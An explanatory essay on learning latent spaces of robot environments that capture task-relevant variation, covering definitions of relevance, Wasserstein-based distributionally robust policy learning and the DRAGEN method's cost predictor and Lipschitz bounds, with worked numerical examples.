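# Learning latent spaces of environments that capture task-relevant variation for robust robot policies

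## What is a task-relevant difference between two environments?

Robots that learn their behaviour from data tend to fail when objects and surroundings differ from those in their training. One branch of robot learning tries to make them more robust by learning a compact numerical description of the things a robot may encounter. Descriptions should be close together when the things they describe are alike for the task and far apart when they are not, so that training can concentrate on the differences that would make the robot fail. This requires defining which differences matter.

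A robot arm that has learned in simulation to pick up a few hundred mugs may have to handle different mugs in a real kitchen. Some are a new colour, while others have a narrower opening or a handle too tight for the gripper's finger. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) studies nearly this case, and its terms apply to the whole subject. The *environment*, written E, is everything outside the robot that it has to cope with, such as the mug in this example or the visual backdrop in other tasks. The *policy* π is the learned function that turns the robot's observations, such as camera images, into actions. Running π in E yields a *cost* C_E(π), a number that is high when the robot does badly. Many papers instead use a *reward*, which is the cost with its sign reversed. In Ren and Majumdar's grasping experiments, an object's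 cost rose with the friction the gripper needed to lift it.

The mismatch between the training mugs and the kitchen mugs is a *distribution shift*, and even a mild one can badly degrade a policy's performance. In another of their experiments, a policy had to swing a pendulum upright using images from a camera mounted on it, which faced a coloured backdrop with an elliptical landmark. Policies trained on 200 such backdrops, without any measures against shift, earned a normalised reward of 0.89 on backdrops of the training kind, but only 0.36 when the landmark was closer to the centre.

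A mug stored as a 3D mesh takes many numbers to describe. An *encoder* g compresses it into a short list of numbers, the *latent* z = g(E), and a *decoder* f turns a latent back into a mug, E′ = f(z). The space of such lists is the *latent space*. Changing a latent slightly and decoding it gives a slightly different mug. Whether the paint or the handle changes depends on how the encoder's training arranged the latent space.

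### Three tests of relevance

Most people would probably agree with Ren and Majumdar's example that an object's shape matters for grasping and its colour does not. But the literature has at least three ways of defining "matters" precisely, and the same feature of a mug can matter under one definition and not under another.

Ren and Majumdar judge relevance by the current policy's cost. A property of the environment is task-relevant if changing it while holding π fixed changes C_E(π). This test requires only running the policy one already has, but the result depends on the policy as much as on the environment, so a property's relevance can change during training. A half-trained policy may rely on colour, for example, in which case repainting a mug raises the policy's cost. Ren and Majumdar acknowledge this. In their pendulum experiment, the first backdrops their method generated varied in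 colour as well as in the landmark's size and position, and the colour variation faded only as the policy improved.

Another definition counts a difference as task-relevant if it changes the best action. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) measures the distance between two situations by how far their optimal actions differ, plus a discounted term for how far the optimal actions differ afterwards. In one of its test cases, a game, a block must jump over an obstacle, starting at an exact distance from it. The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can lie at 11 heights, giving 286 versions of the game. Of these two variables, only the obstacle's position affects when the block should jump. By the same standard, a mug's colour is irrelevant to grasping even if it confuses the current policy.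 Applying this standard requires the optimal policy for the training environments, or a decent approximation to it.

A third answer defines relevance by the effect on present and future rewards. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) counts a property as relevant if it influences the reward now or influences something later that in turn influences reward. For example, a film of oil on the handle doesn't affect the reward while the arm is reaching for the mug, but it does a moment later, when the mug slips. Applying this definition recursively leads to bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent next states under every action.

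Agarwal and colleagues point out that two environments can have the same best actions but different future rewards, or the reverse. The best grip on the oily mug may be the same as on a clean one, yet earn less reward on average. If a clean mug is turned so that its handle points left instead of right, the arm has to reach somewhere else but earns the same reward.

*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives a minimal version of the mug-turning case, with two states that have the same value under optimal behaviour but different optimal actions, *a* in the first and *b* in the second. With a reward of K per step and a discount factor of 0.9, both states are worth 10K, so they are identical if judged by the best the robot can achieve. Bisimulation compares them action by action and places them 10K apart, which is the full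 value of either state. So "changes future rewards" is an incomplete definition unless it specifies which actions count. Castro proposes counting only the actions of a given policy, on the grounds that a difference should not count if it appears only under actions the policy never takes. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the dependence on the policy that made the cost test unstable.

The choice between the tests probably has to depend on what the latent is for. Ren and Majumdar's grasping policy searches the whole overhead image for a grasp, at six rotations, so the cost of an object does not depend on its position or orientation. Position is therefore irrelevant by the cost test, but highly relevant by the best-action test, because the gripper has to go to the object. The cost test suits someone choosing new mugs to train on, who gains nothing from the same mug ten centimetres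 to the left. The best-action test suits a policy choosing where to close the gripper, which it can hardly do without the object's position.

### Relevance belongs to a task

Strictly speaking, a property is relevant only to a particular task. If the instruction changes from "pick up the mug" to "take the red mug", colour then passes all three tests, even though the mugs are the same and only the cost function has changed.

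*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) builds a method on this point. Its simulated tabletop has 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. Given an instruction, a language model (GPT-4) decides whether each of these is relevant to the task, the system blanks out everything else in the image, and the policy learns from what remains. If the instruction is to fetch something that can hold water, a pan, bowl or container of any colour will do. The paper also shows why demonstrations alone may not identify the task. If a robot picks up an orange and carries it to someone, the recorded motion is consistent with grabbing an object, grabbing an orange, or giving a person an orange, and each of these tasks makes a different set of properties relevant.

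Two people may even care about different things when they give the same instruction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses the running example of a robot fetching coffee, whose reward is a weighted sum of features of the scene, such as the distance to some object. The list of features can lack something the user cares about, include something the user does not care about, or describe the right thing at the wrong level of generality. When the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system adds the distance to the laptop, broadens it to electronics in general and drops a feature about a bowl. In one test scene, set in a kitchen, the robot must keep away from a hot stove and a hot kettle, and a fridge serves as a *distractor*, an object that is in view but has no bearing on how the user wants the job done. The fridge would become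 relevant if the user asked for milk instead.

A distractor also has to be visible to the robot. In Ren and Majumdar's grasping experiments, the robot received a heightmap, an overhead image that records only height, so an object's colour could not mislead the policy. With an ordinary camera, the policy has to learn to ignore colour when the task is simply to grasp an object. But if the task changes to picking up a red mug, an encoder that has learned to discard colour can't distinguish that mug from others of the same shape.

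### A latent for the environment, or one for each observation

Research papers use "latent" for two different things. Ren and Majumdar use it for an encoding of a whole environment. A mug's shape stays fixed during an *episode* (one attempt at the task), so one latent per mug is enough. They use the latent to generate more mugs for training and never give it to the policy as an input.

Most work on distractors encodes each observation rather than the environment. At every time step t, the encoder maps the current image x_t to a latent that the policy acts on. This latent has to track what changes within the episode, including the robot's own arm, which is not part of the environment. For manipulation, *JEPA-VLA* (2026), a paper on visual representations for large pretrained robot policies, treats the states of the arm and of movable objects as relevant, and background texture and lighting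 as nuisance factors.

The standard formal model for the per-observation case is the *exogenous block Markov decision process*, which Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of the next state after each action, and a reward. In the *block* version the robot does not observe the state z directly. It receives an observation x drawn from a distribution q(x | z), and no observation can arise from two different states, so that in principle each image identifies the state behind it. The *exogenous* version then splits the state in two:

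z = (s, ξ)

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

reward = R(s, a)

Here s is the relevant part, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the noise, a is the action, and a prime marks the next time step. In the second line, the next s depends on the current s and the action, while the next ξ depends only on the current ξ. Their starting values are also independent. Since ξ affects neither the reward nor s, the best action depends only on s, and an ideal encoder would map every image to its s and discard the rest. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes this ideal as two steps, first recovering z from x and then removing ξ.

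Efroni and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent walking beside a pond. The agent's position on the path is s, and the ducks, swaying trees and changing light are ξ. These change in partly predictable ways, unlike static on a screen. Ducks swim along continuous paths, so an encoder trained to predict the next image does better if it learns their movement. But with 100 positions on the path and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, it would then have to represent 100,000 combined states, when the agent only needs to distinguish the 100 positions. For cases where s evolves almost deterministically, Efroni and colleagues prove that their algorithm can explore with a number of samples of order (SA)²H · log(|F|/δ), which does not include the number of duck arrangements. Here S is the number of relevant states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, |F| the number of candidate models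 and δ the permitted chance of failure.

The model also applies to the mug. The mug's shape is a component of s that no action changes, and the colour of the wall behind it is a component of ξ that happens to stay constant.

Efroni and colleagues describe s as the information that the agent can manipulate, while Luo and colleagues describe it as the task-relevant state, which is not the same thing. A driver cannot control the other cars on the road but needs to pay attention to them. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control with visual distractors, accordingly puts all vehicles and obstacles in s and leaves the background scenery to ξ. The formula permits this because parts of s may evolve independently of the action. Conversely, a napkin that the arm can push around the table must belong to s, even if it makes no difference to the grasp, because nothing in ξ can depend on the arm's actions.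 The model therefore guarantees that nothing in ξ matters to the task, but s may still contain irrelevant information unless one also asks for the smallest sufficient s, as *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) does with the same model.

Real scenes can break the assumptions too. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that the definition is stricter than an earlier one, because it allows no interaction between the noise and the controllable state. Ducks that scatter when the walker comes near violate this condition. A mug whose handle faces away from the camera violates the block assumption, because the same image could come from a mug with a wide handle or a narrow one. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), which uses a closely related split, requires that the irrelevant part carry no information about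 the reward. If the red mugs in a training set happen to be the easy ones, colour carries such information, and an encoder may class it as relevant.

### Why pixel distance misleads

The distance between images of two environments doesn't reliably measure their task-relevant difference. Suppose a robot grasps a mug by putting a finger through its handle, and the mug covers 2,000 pixels of a small image. Repainting the mug changes all 2,000 pixels but doesn't affect the grasp. Narrowing the gap inside the handle by four pixels, over a height of thirty, changes only 120 pixels, but the finger no longer fits. If every changed pixel changes by the same amount, the Euclidean distance from the original image is proportional to √2000, about 45, for the repainted mug and √120, about 11, for the mug with the narrower gap. The repainted mug is therefore about four times as far from the original as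 the mug that the robot can no longer grasp in the same way.

Ren and Majumdar also object that most small changes to an image's pixels do not correspond to any realistic change in an environment. For example, changes too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture.

Encoding the image does not by itself remove the problem, because an encoder and decoder trained only to reproduce their input need the irrelevant details as much as the relevant ones, as Zhang and colleagues observe. This becomes a serious problem when a policy is trained to cope with every set of environments within some distance of its data (a Wasserstein ball, in the version that Ren and Majumdar use). If distance mostly reflects paint, the ball can be very large and still contain little except repainted mugs, and the resulting policy will be robust to colour but no better with an unfamiliar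 handle.

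## How can robustness be defined over a learned latent space?

Ordinary training minimises a policy's average cost over the environments in its training set. A policy can do well by that measure and still drop every mug with a narrow handle, provided the training set has few of them. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) instead minimises the largest average cost over a set 𝒫 of distributions, each of which is a different mix of environments:

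min over π of max over P ∈ 𝒫 of E_{E∼P}[C_E(π)]

The inner maximisation finds the mix on which the current policy does worst. It is often pictured as an adversary who picks the mix after seeing the policy. The outer minimisation chooses the policy whose worst mix is least bad. If 𝒫 contains only the training distribution P₀, this is ordinary training. If 𝒫 contains every possible distribution, the adversary can always pick an object that no gripper could lift, so all policies do equally badly. Robustness therefore depends on a sensible choice of 𝒫, which the DRO literature calls the *ambiguity set*.

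Ren and Majumdar build 𝒫 in the latent space. They encode the M training environments, give each latent a probability of 1/M, and let 𝒫 contain every distribution of latents within a fixed distance of this uniform distribution. Since each latent decodes to a mug, a distribution of latents also describes a distribution of mugs. Defining 𝒫 requires a distance between latents and a distance between distributions.

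### Why the Wasserstein distance

The *Wasserstein distance* treats two distributions as two piles of sand. A plan for reshaping one pile into the other specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. Its cost is the amount of sand multiplied by the distance travelled, added up over all the movements, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, P₀) = min over plans of E[d(z, z₀)]

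Here z₀ is where a random grain starts, z is where it ends up, and d is the straight-line distance between two latents. The set 𝒫 is the *Wasserstein ball* of radius ρ (rho), which contains every P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ.

The radius limits the average movement of the latents, so a single latent can move much further. With 100 training mugs and ρ = 0.1, the adversary may shift every latent by 0.1, or shift one by 10 and leave the other 99 unchanged.

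Ren and Majumdar explain their choice of distance with objects that differ only in length, encoded so that the latent is the length in metres. Take three uniform distributions, on [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3]. Lengthening every object in [0, 1] by one metre produces [1, 2], and lengthening them by two metres produces [2, 3]. No smaller changes would suffice, so the distances are 1 and 2. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, another common way of comparing distributions, depends only on the probabilities that they assign to the same point. It is infinite if the first distribution puts probability where the second puts none. This happens in both comparisons, so the KL divergence doesn't show that [1, 2] is closer to [0, 1] than [2, 3] is.

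When the training set is finite, a KL ball around it contains only different weightings of the same examples. With 100 mugs, the adversary could make the narrow-handled ones more common but could not introduce a narrower handle. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions containing new mugs, which is why Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, credit it with some robustness to unseen data.

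This freedom makes the definition of robustness depend mostly on the distance between individual latents. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, separates the choice of metric, which determines which changes are admissible, from the choice of radius, which determines how cautious the resulting policy will be. When an encoder supplies the metric, training the encoder therefore determines what the policy should be robust to.

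### Replacing the radius with a price

Searching every distribution in the ball is intractable. Ren and Majumdar adopt a way around this from Sinha and colleagues, who developed it for supervised learning. It drops the limit ρ and charges the adversary a price λ (lambda) for each unit of distance:

max over P of { E_{z∼P}[C(z)] − λ W(P, P₀) }

C(z) is shorthand for the policy's cost in the decoded environment f(z). Replacing a hard limit with a price in this way is a *Lagrangian relaxation*. It makes the problem much easier, because without a shared budget, the best destination for one latent does not depend on where the others go. The adversary can take each training latent z₀ separately and move it to whichever z has the highest cost after paying for the move:

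E_{z₀∼P₀}[ max over z of { C(z) − λ d(z, z₀) } ]

This *dual form* replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with one small search per training environment. Each search is over 16 numbers in Ren and Majumdar's pendulum experiments and 128 in their grasping experiments.

Sinha and colleagues also relate the penalty λ exactly to the radius ρ. The worst case over the ball equals the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of λρ plus the dual expression. So every radius has a matching penalty, but finding it would mean solving the problem for many values of λ. They fix λ instead, so one measures the radius afterwards from how far the latents moved.

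The two papers penalize distance differently. Sinha and colleagues typically use the squared distance. If the cost is smooth and λ is large enough, the inner problem then has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find, but a large λ permits only small to moderate changes. Ren and Majumdar use the plain distance. Suppose the cost rises by at most 0.04 per unit of distance, which is the slope they aim for when training their cost predictor. If λ is 0.05, the penalty for any move exceeds the rise in cost, so the best z is z₀ itself. If λ is 0.03, the latent keeps moving for as long as the slope ahead stays above 0.03, which could be a long way. With squared distance, by contrast, a steady slope of 0.04 and a λ of 0.01 make the best move exactly 2 units.

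Limiting the slope also limits how much the average predicted cost can rise within the ball. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a standard result on the Wasserstein distance, implies that if a function rises by at most L per unit of distance, no distribution in the ball can raise its average by more than Lρ. With L = 0.04 and ρ = 2, the limit is 0.08. This bound applies only to the predicted cost. The true cost of a decoded mug may be much higher if the predictor is wrong about that mug, and errors are most likely far from the training data.

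### From a moved latent to a new mug

Ren and Majumdar need the predictor because the true cost comes from a simulator, which provides no gradient. They write C̃(z) for the predicted cost and perturb a training latent by gradient ascent with step size η:

z ← z + η ∇_z [ C̃(z) − λ d(z, z₀) ]

They found it hard to choose a number of steps, so they continue until the predicted cost has risen by a set fraction of its range over the current environments (a fifth in the pendulum experiments and a tenth in grasping). The decoder then turns z into a new environment, for example a mug with a smaller opening. Each round produces 64 new backdrops or 128 new objects. They add these to the training set, train the policy on the enlarged set, and refit the encoder, decoder and cost predictor before the next round. The procedure runs for 30 rounds.

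This only roughly approximates the original problem. An exact adversary would concentrate its changes on the mugs where a small change raises cost the most, whereas the stopping rule uses the same target rise in predicted cost for every latent it perturbs. The policy trains on old and new environments together, so it minimises an average over a harder mix rather than a true worst case. Since generated mugs serve as starting points in later rounds, the last ones can lie well outside any ball around the original data. I read the ball as the motivation for the algorithm rather than as a guarantee about the finished policy.

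*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance between images in a classifier's last hidden layer, the list of features from which the network computes its answer, rather than in pixel space. It still alters pixels directly to search for images that raise the classifier's loss. The distance between examples with different labels is infinite, so an altered 3 must keep the label 3. A pixel change that leaves the last layer's features unchanged adds no distance, but it doesn't raise the loss either, because the loss depends on the image only through those features.

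Volpi and colleagues' distance serves nearly the opposite purpose to Ren and Majumdar's. Volpi and colleagues want images to keep their meaning while their appearance changes, and give the example of adding colour to a greyscale picture. Ren and Majumdar want a mug's handle itself to change, since a mug with a narrower handle is a legitimate new object to grasp. Volpi and colleagues also have no decoder, so nothing in their method forces the altered pixels to form a realistic picture. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that their constraint keeps the new images too close to the originals, and adds a term that encourages larger changes. The right amount of change is hard to know in advance, so Volpi and colleagues train several models with different penalties on distance and, for each test image, use the most confident one.

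### Do irrelevant directions spoil the ball?

A ball in the latent space that contains little except repainted mugs won't prepare a policy for new shapes. It doesn't follow that colour directions in the space do harm.

Split the latent into a colour part c and a shape part s, and suppose the policy's cost depends only on s. Moving a latent from (c₀, s₀) to (c, s) covers a distance of √(|c − c₀|² + |s − s₀|²). Moving it to (c₀, s) produces the same cost and covers only |s − s₀|. An exact adversary therefore gains nothing by changing colour, and the worst case over the ball is the same however many colour dimensions the latent has, even if it has none. Pixel distance made repainting a mug four times as large a change as narrowing its handle, but an exact adversary would still narrow the handle. The real weakness of pixel distance is that it allows unrealistic pixel changes that are smaller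 than either of these.

The latent space can still fail if it omits shape. If the encoder records only colour, the adversary can't vary anything useful, because the decoder can only return similar mugs in different colours. Increasing the radius doesn't help. Worse, the policy will look robust, because its worst-case performance will be almost as good as its average.

The adversary also changes colour when the policy still reacts to it. Suppose the cost rises by 0.03 per unit of colour and by 0.02 per unit of shape. A step in the steepest direction then has 9/13 of its squared length, about 69%, in colour. Training on the repainted mugs is still partly useful, because it should reduce the policy's sensitivity to colour, which is a real defect. As that sensitivity falls, the steepest direction turns towards shape, which fits the fading of colour variation that Ren and Majumdar saw in their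 pendulum experiment. Until then, colour uses up rounds of training.

Irrelevant latent dimensions cause the most obvious problems when perturbations are random. If 2 of 16 dimensions affect the task, a random step puts on average one eighth of its squared length into them. It must therefore be about 2.8 times as long as a step confined to those two dimensions to change them by the same amount. With 2 relevant dimensions out of 128, the share falls to 1/64 and the step must be 8 times as long, which takes it much further from the data the decoder was trained on. About half of small random steps also make the environment easier.

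Gradient ascent on a learned predictor falls between these cases, because the predictor's errors can point in irrelevant directions. Suppose the predicted cost has the correct slope in the plane of the 2 relevant dimensions and a false slope, a quarter as steep, in each of the others. The relevant dimensions then account for 53% of a step's squared length when there are 16 dimensions in total, but only 11% when there are 128. Many small errors can therefore divert most of the search into irrelevant dimensions, even if the policy ignores colour.

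Irrelevant directions can also lead someone to choose too large a radius. Suppose the mugs in a kitchen all differ from the training mugs by 3 units in colour and 1 unit in shape, so they lie √10, or about 3.2, units away. A ball large enough to contain them also lets the adversary change the shape by 3.2 units, though the real mugs differ by only 1. The policy then has to prepare for much stranger mugs than it will meet. Sinha and colleagues note that an infinite transport cost can forbid movement along chosen coordinates. This would solve the problem for colour only if colour has its own coordinates.

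### Keeping the worst case realistic

A latent that has moved far may no longer decode to anything like a mug. Ren and Majumdar acknowledge that an autoencoder is not strictly a generative model, and rely on the observation that changing its latents produces meaningful variations in practice. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) describes the general aim as finding distributions that are "adverse but plausible". Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to build plausibility into the search itself.

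The dual form has its own limits here. In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that moving each sample separately is reliable only for small moves, because the inner problem can have several solutions when the penalty on distance is small. It also yields worst cases only for the training samples, so each new sample requires a new search. They instead train a network that maps any sample to its worst-case counterpart, alongside the model being made robust. Their convergence result covers both large and small moves, but it guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the true worst case. The map is still subject to a Wasserstein penalty, so it makes the search more general but does not by itself make the results more realistic.

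*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) defines the set 𝒫 differently, using a generative model such as a diffusion model, which produces samples by gradually removing noise. 𝒫 contains every distribution the model can produce with weights θ that keep its reconstruction loss on the training data below a limit ε. The adversary adjusts the generator's weights instead of moving individual latents. Wen and Yang's earlier paper, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), uses a set of this kind, and *3D-Learning* (2026) applies one to models trained to make predictions that lead to good decisions.

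Wen and Yang prove that the reconstruction loss, plus terms that don't depend on θ, bounds the divergence KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ). Because P₀ comes first, the divergence is infinite if the generator can't produce something that occurs in the training distribution, but it can stay finite if the generator produces something new. Unlike the usual KL ball, the set can therefore include unfamiliar mugs. Wen and Yang criticise Ren and Majumdar's method for remaining within the Wasserstein framework, because they think relaxed Wasserstein sets admit many invalid distributions and training against those makes the solution too cautious.

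Their bound gives weaker protection than it may appear to. If a generator produces ordinary mugs 90% of the time and nonsense the other 10%, the divergence is only −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. An adversary could use that 10% for impossible objects. In practice, the generator presumably prevents this, since it may have no easy way to produce nonsense while still reproducing the training data well.

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) limits the worst case to what a chosen generator can produce and measures distance between distributions with the *Sinkhorn divergence*, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance that can be estimated from samples alone. The method was tested on a simulated robot crossing a space among pedestrians, with a pretrained model forecasting where the people would walk. In 200 tasks, a robot that trusted the forecasts collided 22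 times. Planning against the worst case within the generator's range reduced this to 11, and the robot reached its goal in 195 tasks. When the adversary could instead move the forecast paths freely, under an ordinary Wasserstein-type penalty, the robot collided 34 times and reached its goal in only 142 tasks, even though it kept further from people on average.

This is the most direct evidence that unrealistic worst cases can make a robot less safe, but it comes from one simulated task, and the 200 trials use only 50 scenes. Reweighting the original forecasts with a KL set alone reduced collisions to 14, compared with 11 for the generator-based method, a difference too small to mean much. The difference in near misses is clearer, with 90 for reweighting and 55 for the generator-based method.

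Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with Wen and Yang's on a retail problem in which the planner must order stock before knowing the demand. Wen and Yang's method led the planner to order far too much, at an average cost of 1,712. The average cost was 1,230 with no robustness and 1,203 with Zhang and colleagues' method. On a synthetic version of the problem, however, Wen and Yang's method beat the non-robust baseline. A planner can therefore be too cautious even with a realistic generator, and the size of the set still has to suit the problem.

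Zhang and colleagues' method searches by following the gradient of the loss through the generated samples. A grasping simulator has no such gradient, a problem Ren and Majumdar also faced, so an adversary using this method to generate mugs would still need a learned estimate of the cost.

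## How is the latent space trained to follow the task?

Ren and Majumdar estimate the cost with a small network, the *cost predictor*, which they train together with the encoder and decoder. Each training example is an environment paired with a cost. For a mug, the simulator runs the current policy and records how badly it did, and the predictor predicts that cost from the mug's latent. When the prediction is wrong, training can adjust both the predictor and the mug's latent, so the task influences how the latent space is arranged. The full method is called DRAGEN (Distributionally Robust policy learning via Adversarial Generation of ENvironments).

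### Four terms in one loss

Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

loss = reconstruction + a · cost prediction + b · Lipschitz + c · latent norm

The *reconstruction* term measures how much the decoded mug differs from the original. Without it, the encoder could keep only the cost, and the decoder would have to build a whole mug from a number such as 0.3. That would be a problem because the method relies on decoding new latents into objects that the robot can practise on.

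The *cost-prediction* term measures the error in the predicted cost. It gives the search for harder mugs a gradient to follow. It also makes the encoder keep details that matter to the policy but hardly affect reconstruction, such as a handle gap that is a few pixels too narrow for the gripper's finger.

The *Lipschitz* term limits how steeply the predicted cost can change across the latent space. Without this limit, the encoder could put an easy mug right next to an impossible one, and the predictor could still assign a low cost to the first and a high cost to the second. A ball around a latent could then contain any mix of costs, so it would have no connection to the task.

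Finally, the *latent-norm* term penalises latents that lie far from the origin. This stops the encoder from meeting a limit on the slope just by scaling up the latents. Multiplying every latent by 100, for example, would make every slope 100 times gentler without changing how the latents are arranged. The penalty should also keep the latents close enough together that one moved a short way still lands near some that the decoder has seen.

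The Lipschitz term separates latents only when combined with the cost-prediction term. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every mug has a slope of zero, so it satisfies any Lipschitz limit wherever the latents are. If the predictor must also predict the costs accurately, the limit pushes the latents of mugs with different costs apart.

### What "gamma-cost-predictive" means

Ren and Majumdar call a latent space *γ-cost-predictive* (γ is the Greek letter gamma) if the cost changes by at most γ per unit of latent distance. For any two latents z₁ and z₂,

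|C(z₁) − C(z₂)| ≤ γ · d(z₁, z₂)

In other words, γ is a Lipschitz constant of the cost. Nobody can check this for the true cost at every latent, since each check requires a simulation. Training can enforce it for the predicted cost C̃, however, because the predictor is a small network whose steepest possible slope follows from its weights. The predictor has two layers, each ending in a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

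C̃(z) = σ(W₂ σ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

The slope of a sigmoid is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). This is a product of two numbers that add up to 1, so it is largest when both are one half, which gives 1/4. Multiplication by a matrix W lengthens a vector by at most a factor ‖W‖, the norm of the matrix. A small change in z therefore grows by at most ‖W₁‖ in the first multiplication, shrinks to at most a quarter of that in the first sigmoid, grows by at most ‖W₂‖ in the second multiplication and shrinks to at most a quarter again at the output. The chain rule multiplies these factors:

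γ ≤ ¼ · ‖W₂‖ · ¼ · ‖W₁‖ = ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ / 16

To reach the target of 0.04, training must reduce the product of the two norms to 0.64. The bound holds everywhere in the latent space, including the gaps between training latents where the search for new mugs will take place. A penalty on the slopes between pairs of training mugs would not cover those gaps.

### A worked example

Suppose the predictor's constant is 0.04 and two mugs have predicted costs of 0.3 and 0.5. Rearranging the inequality gives

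d(z₁, z₂) ≥ 0.2 / 0.04 = 5

so their latents lie at least 5 units apart. In the other direction, a Wasserstein ball of radius 5 can raise the average predicted cost by at most 0.04 × 5 = 0.2.

No latent moves if the penalty λ per unit of distance is 0.04 or more, because the penalty is then at least as large as any rise in predicted cost. A smaller λ can still stop some latents, because the output sigmoid flattens towards its ends. At a predicted cost of 0.9, its slope is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 at a predicted cost of 0.5, so the predicted cost can rise by at most 0.0144 per unit of distance. With λ = 0.02, the latent of a mug with a predicted cost of 0.9 therefore stays where it is, while one at 0.5 may still move.

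The flattening also stretches the latent space among very hard and very easy mugs. Going from a predicted cost of 0.45 to 0.55 takes a distance of at least 2.5 units, but going from 0.85 to 0.95 takes at least 7.6, about three times as much. The same ratio holds for an equal difference in cost among very easy mugs.

### The training loop

Before each search for harder environments, the simulator runs the current policy in every environment in the training set, including those generated in earlier rounds. The encoder, decoder and cost predictor then train on the resulting costs, so each search is based on the current policy's weaknesses.

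The search stops once a latent's predicted cost has risen by a set fraction of the range of predicted costs, a rule that Ren and Majumdar call *target ascent*. They use a fifth for the pendulum and a tenth for grasping. If predicted costs run from 0.1 to 0.9, these fractions require rises of 0.16 and 0.08. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.04, the latent must move at least 4 units for the first and 2 for the second. There is no maximum distance, so a latent may move much further where the predicted cost rises slowly.

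The paper's hyperparameter tables don't give a value for λ. Target ascent probably mostly determines how far the latents move, so the theory's distance penalty is probably less important in practice than the derivation suggests.

### Predicted cost and true cost

To turn these bounds on the predicted cost into bounds on the true cost, one has to know how wrong the predictor can be. Suppose its error is at most ε (epsilon) at every latent the adversary could reach. The true average could then exceed the predicted average by ε after the move and fall short of it by ε before the move, so the average true cost can rise by at most

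0.04ρ + 2ε

With ρ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.4, twice the limit for the predicted cost. Comparing predictions with simulations makes ε easy to measure at the training latents, but ε is unknown at other latents, which the search is designed to visit.

The loop corrects overestimates of difficulty better than underestimates. If the predictor overestimates the difficulty of a mug, the search may generate that mug, but the simulator then measures its true difficulty in the next round and the predictor is trained on the result. If the predictor underestimates the difficulty of a mug on which the policy would fail, the search doesn't generate it, so the mug never enters the training set and the loop never detects the error.

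Grasping is also hard for any smooth predictor, because contact can be abrupt. Suppose a gripper's finger is 20 millimetres wide, so it fits a handle gap of 21 millimetres, where the cost is 0.1, but not one of 19 millimetres, where the cost is 0.9. A predictor with a Lipschitz constant of 0.04 can match both costs only if the two latents are at least 20 units apart. If the encoder places them that far apart, the 2-millimetre change takes up a long stretch of the latent space, so the search can closely examine the widths that decide success. If the encoder places them only 10 units apart, the predicted costs can differ by at most 0.4, and at least one of them must be wrong by 0.2 or more.

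### The Lipschitz condition works in one direction

The Lipschitz condition forces the latents of mugs with different predicted costs apart, so nearby latents have similar predicted costs. But mugs with similar predicted costs can still have latents that are far apart. If two mugs have equal predicted costs, the inequality only requires the distance between their latents to be at least zero, which is always true.

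Suppose there are four mugs, one for each combination of colour (red or blue) and handle (wide or narrow), and the task cost is 0.1 for the wide-handled mugs and 0.5 for the narrow-handled ones, whatever their colour. With a constant of 0.04, wide-handled and narrow-handled mugs must be at least 10 units apart. The encoder could satisfy this condition by placing the mugs at ±5 along a shape direction and ±0.5 along a colour direction, so that repainting a mug moves it 1 unit. It could also satisfy it with ±5 for shape and ±15 for colour, so that repainting a mug moves it 30 units, three times as far as changing its handle.

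The latent-norm term penalizes the compact layout less than the spread-out one. The average squared distance from the origin is 25.25 in the compact layout and 250 in the spread-out one. The Lipschitz condition requires the full 10 units along the shape direction, so the encoder can reduce this distance only by moving points closer together along the colour direction.

The reconstruction term keeps colour in the latent, probably squeezed into a small range. If the red and the blue mug had the same latent, the decoder could not return the right colour for both, and the reconstruction error would rise. Because the predicted cost hardly changes with colour, DRAGEN gives colour little weight in the search but does not remove it. None of the four terms gives colour its own direction in the latent space, so a step that narrows a handle may also change the mug's colour.

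One could also try to pull together mugs with equal costs. There is a close parallel in *Bayesian optimisation*, a family of methods for finding the best input to a resource-intensive function in few trials. *Advancing Bayesian Optimization via Learning Correlated Latent Space* (2023) aims for a high correlation between the distance separating two latents and the difference in their objective values. It penalises slopes steeper than an adjustable limit L, which also pushes L down, and keeps the average distance between latents constant.

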